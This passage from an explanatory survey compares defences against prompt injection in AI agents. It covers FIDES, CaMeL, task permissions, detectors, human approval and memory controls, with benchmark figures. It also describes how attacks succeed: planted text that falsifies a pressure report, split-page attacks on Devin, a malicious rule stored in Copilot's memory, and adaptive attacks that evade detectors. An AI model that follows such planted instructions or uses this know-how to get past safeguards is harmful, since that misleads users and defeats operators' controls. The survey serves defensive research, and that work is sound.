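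Sometimes the next step depends on what a document contains, for example whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, as in *L3M*, and let the planning model see that answer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to numbers and choices from a fixed list. Its shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. No injection succeeded in the paper's three case studies, but its threat model excludes misleading content, so a fake glowing review could still earn a high score and sell a bad product.

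Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and checked the apparent successes by hand. The ordinary agent allowed 152 injections, an agent with a tool filter allowed 20, and FIDES allowed 21 with its rules turned off. With the rules on, no real injection succeeded. Keeping text in containers was not enough on its own because the planning model could open them at any time. A stricter design that never opened them also stopped every attack, even without rules, but it could not do tasks that required reading the text.

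The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, the rules cut task completion from 84 to 44 per cent, and FIDES raised it to 61 per cent. With GPT-4o, FIDES reached only 50 per cent, partly because that model confused the names of containers or made unnecessary calls. A current model might well do better. Some of the loss will remain with any model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

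CaMeL's seven-point loss looks much smaller, but the two designs ran with different models and policies, so the figures do not show which is more practical.

Costa and colleagues write that FIDES does not protect against attacks such as AgentDojo's planted hotel recommendation, because they neither change the agent's plan nor leak private data. They point out that the recommendation still carries an untrusted label, which an interface could display. The label would be accurate but not very informative for the manager, since every summary of a supplier's contract would carry it, whether or not the contract contained an attack. A stricter policy could exclude untrusted text from answers, but then the assistant could not summarise the contract at all.

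FIDES can also leak a little private information through the agent's tool calls. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly all outgoing calls after the agent had read anything private.

### The model as an untrusted component

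Fixed rules and detectors fail in different ways, so combining them should let fewer attacks through. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with two small open models. The agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, and faced 156 attacks under each defence. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
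|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with marks on outside text | 42% | 40% |
| Marks and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Strict checks on tool arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions written for the task | 1% | 8% |
| Task permissions, marks and a detector | 0% | 0% |

The task permissions allow only the calls and arguments that the user's request authorises, and they stop confidential data from leaving. With these permissions in place, the larger model still tried to make the attacker's call in 84 per cent of cases, but nearly all of those calls failed. The calls that succeeded with either model all came from a single task. In that task, the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings, and the planted text made it falsify the report, which a rule about who may write to which file cannot detect.

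Adding marks and a detector stopped these attacks as well. This is good evidence for layering, because the detector covered a harm that the permissions did not prevent. The evidence is limited, though, because the attacks were fixed in advance and reports were scored as falsified only if they contained the attacker's exact phrase, which may have missed paraphrases. The permissions also matched the standard that Aljumaily and colleagues used to judge whether an action was authorised, so the permissions' near-perfect record on other tasks is less surprising.

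The larger model still completed every ordinary task with the extra layers in place. The smaller model completed 71 per cent with permissions alone and 44 per cent with the marks and detector added. Permissions alone helped the smaller model, which without a defence completed only 50 per cent and often made unauthorised calls by itself.

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated an attacker who fully controls the model and tries every available attack. Task permissions let 23.1 per cent of these attacks through, and adding marks and a detector did not change that figure. The simulation assumes that a detector gives no protection in this situation, so the result is more an illustration of the worst case than a measurement of it. Still, an operator who wants an upper limit on possible damage should calculate it from the fixed rules alone and treat the detector as a way to reduce incidents.

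### Where human approval helps

Human approval is the usual answer when software has no rule for deciding whether an action is acceptable. Aljumaily and colleagues examined it only in simulation. Their simulated reviewer initially misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, and more when tired or when an attacker sends many requests in a row.

When the reviewer was the only barrier, an attacker who controlled the model carried out a severe action every time. Even a reviewer who never tired failed in 92.6 per cent of cases, because a small chance of error on each request adds up over many requests. Limiting each task to one approval request, with the software refusing everything after that, cut the attacker's success rate to 17.3 per cent. A limit of two cut it to 37.4 per cent.

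Approval worked better behind task permissions, but only for some actions. Asking the reviewer about the most severe actions made no difference, because the permissions had already blocked them. Asking about ordinary writes after the agent had read untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent. This produced 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task, or about 11 a day for someone who gave the assistant 20 tasks a day.

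The percentages depend on invented reviewers, and real ones may do worse because approval can become routine. The simulation is more useful for deciding where to put a human reviewer. A reviewer helps most where the software cannot judge the content, as with the pressure report, but only if the reviewer knows the true reading or can look it up. If the purchasing manager approves a summary without opening the contract, the approval adds very little protection.

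### Attackers who respond to the defence

Multiplying published miss rates can be misleading because those rates often change when an attacker knows about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's safety rules. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

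Two defences that each report missing 1 per cent of attacks can't be relied on to let through only one in 10,000 when combined. If an adaptive attacker beats each of them 90 per cent of the time, the pair could let through 81 per cent, even if their failures are independent. The real figure might be lower, since a single text would have to beat both at once.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2026 with an automated attacker that sees only whether each attempt works. PIGuard, a detector, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, and the adapted attacks raised it for all of them except Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls from outside the model.

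Narisetty and colleagues had argued that designs of this kind still lacked a standard, independent test against adaptive attackers, so they ran a small one. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. An attack they wrote to bypass Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. They used a single handmade attack template and a weak model, and a stronger automated attack might succeed more often.

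Both tests suggest that fixed rules hold up better than detectors. This is to be expected, because an attacker can search for wording that a detector misses but cannot change the result of a fixed check by rewording the attack. The attacker has to find a goal that the rules permit. The rules often permit a false report or a misleading summary, so better rules may push attackers towards attacks on content.

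### Nine ways in which attacks differ

An overall success rate may not show which of these attacks a test included. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft and the University of New South Wales, proposed describing each attack along nine dimensions. Each dimension has two categories, and an attack's category affects which defences can work. The table's last column names a safeguard that an attack in the second category may get past.

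| Dimension | First category | Second category | Safeguard at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Rules that restrict only untrusted sources |
| Number of parts | One planted text | Several that work together | Filters that inspect each text separately |
| Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden | A person looking at the displayed page |
| Readability | Plain | Needs decoding or translation | Detectors that cannot read that form |
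| Condition | Always active | Waits for a condition | Test runs that never meet the condition |
| Effect on the agent | One-off | Lasting, such as a stored rule | Controls that end with the session |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related | Detectors that have to tell it from genuine content |
| Intended effect | Changes which tools run | Changes only content or values | Checks on tool names and their order |
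| The user's task | Disrupted | Completed correctly | Checks that the user got the right answer |

Chang and colleagues used the scheme to describe six publicly reported vulnerabilities that together covered both categories of every dimension. In one, planted text in a spreadsheet changed a model's reply, and the terminal program displaying that reply sent data to an outside server. The model did not need to call a tool, so a list of permitted tools would not have helped. In another, two web pages each contained part of an attack on the coding agent Devin. A filter that examined the pages one at a time could have judged both harmless.

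They then applied the scheme to nine benchmarks. Its nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations of categories each, or 144 in total. Together, the benchmarks left 19 of these (13.2 per cent) untested. Fifteen of the 19 were among the 36 combinations that join the less common category from each dimension, such as an attack that is both hidden and lasting. A defence can therefore do well on several benchmarks without being tested against some of the attacks that matter most to a particular operator.

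Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office environment. Each new version concerned the user's own task, took effect only when a condition was met, and changed only content or values. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, had resisted all 40 originals without any defence, but seven of the new versions (17.5 per cent) succeeded.

One of the new attacks (2.5 per cent) succeeded against CaMeL, three against each of two detector-based defences, and eight against MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's request masked and checks for suspicious differences. CaMeL's advantage over the detectors is only two cases, which could easily be chance. The agent also completed only 27.5 per cent of users' tasks with CaMeL, which gave it fewer opportunities to go wrong, compared with 90 per cent with PromptArmor, one of the detector-based defences.

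CaMeL has rules for changes to a tool's arguments, such as a payment's recipient, which Chang and colleagues count as content-only manipulation. It has no rules for checking whether a summary is true, so its low rate does not show that it protects answers.

### Why source rules need memory controls

Chang and colleagues also explain why rules about sources do not cover every attack from an untrusted document. In their Microsoft 365 Copilot case, an ordinary-looking document led the assistant to store a malicious rule after the user answered a question about the summary. The rule stayed in memory and influenced later conversations. Chang and colleagues conclude that an operator needs separate controls on what an agent writes to memory and how it reuses what it has stored.

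They do not regard this as a fault in information-flow control itself, and the design of FIDES supports that view. Its formal model labels whatever a tool writes according to the data that influenced it, so a memory saved from the supplier's contract could still count as untrusted when the assistant recalled it a month later. The protection fails if the memory store discards the label or a separate memory manager saves a note without one. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a single omission could lead the assistant to accept the supplier's claim as fact.

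The source records described among the memory defences would close this gap for actions, though not for answers.

### Designs in use in 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe layered designs, but they place the strictest controls differently. OpenAI lists isolated environments for running code, protection against URLs that leak data, and monitoring. Organisations can also control access by role and keep audit logs. Lockdown Mode adds hard limits on external connections. Most of these controls concern data leaving the system, and many apply regardless of the data's source.

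Microsoft makes the decision depend on the data involved. In May 2026, it released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a set of tools for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for this approach in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The software labels material from public projects as untrusted and material from private projects as trusted. An agent that has read both cannot post publicly by itself, which blocks the theft from private GitHub projects described earlier. An agent that works only with private projects can continue without interruption.

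These labels are convenient but crude. An employee might copy a stranger's bug report into a private project, where it would count as trusted. The Copilot version also covers only selected tools so far.

Microsoft wants to consult people less often and give them better information when it does. In its example, Priya has emailed Alex some unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. An assistant that has read both emails must stop before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could reply automatically. The example involves no attack, so the same rule also catches ordinary mistakes.

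Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a work channel keeps secrets from spreading, but errors can still spread among people with the right access. The policy allows a message if only trusted data influenced the request, or if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the content. The purchasing manager's assistant could therefore read the supplier's contract and post a false price to the purchasing team without asking anyone, because the team is allowed to read the contract.

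Microsoft assumes that a model's mistake or an attacker can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre starts from nearly the same assumption. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives an attack success rate for its complete design in its announcement, so buyers cannot yet compare how well the two designs stop attacks.

### What each layer covers

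The table brings the main layers together according to the harm they act on.

| Layer | Harmful tool actions | False answers | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Makes them rarer | Makes them rarer | Makes saving rarer, but the model may still follow a stored rule |
| Detectors and marks on outside text | Stop many known attacks | Can catch planted instructions, but not plain false statements | The same |
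| Tool filters and Lockdown Mode | Block anything outside the permitted set | No direct effect | No effect unless they also stop saving |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Block calls that break a rule about sources or readers | Can label text as untrusted, but do not check it | Help only if labels survive storage |
| Human approval | Useful for a few requests that the person can verify | Works if someone compares the answer with the original | Works for facts that the user knows |
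| Source records for memories | Block important actions based on untrusted memories | False memories can still influence answers | Make planted items easier to trace and delete |
| Monitoring and logs | May reveal an action afterwards | Seldom show that an answer is wrong | Help trace where a memory came from |

Only some layers reduce the rate of false answers. Suppose the hidden instruction in the contract misleads the model 10 per cent of the time, and a detector independently misses 40 per cent of such attacks. The manager then gets a false price 4 per cent of the time. Adding Lockdown Mode, CaMeL's rules and an approval step for outgoing email doesn't change that figure, because none of them acts on the price. If the manager compares the price with the contract and notices nine errors in ten, the figure falls to 0.4 per cent.
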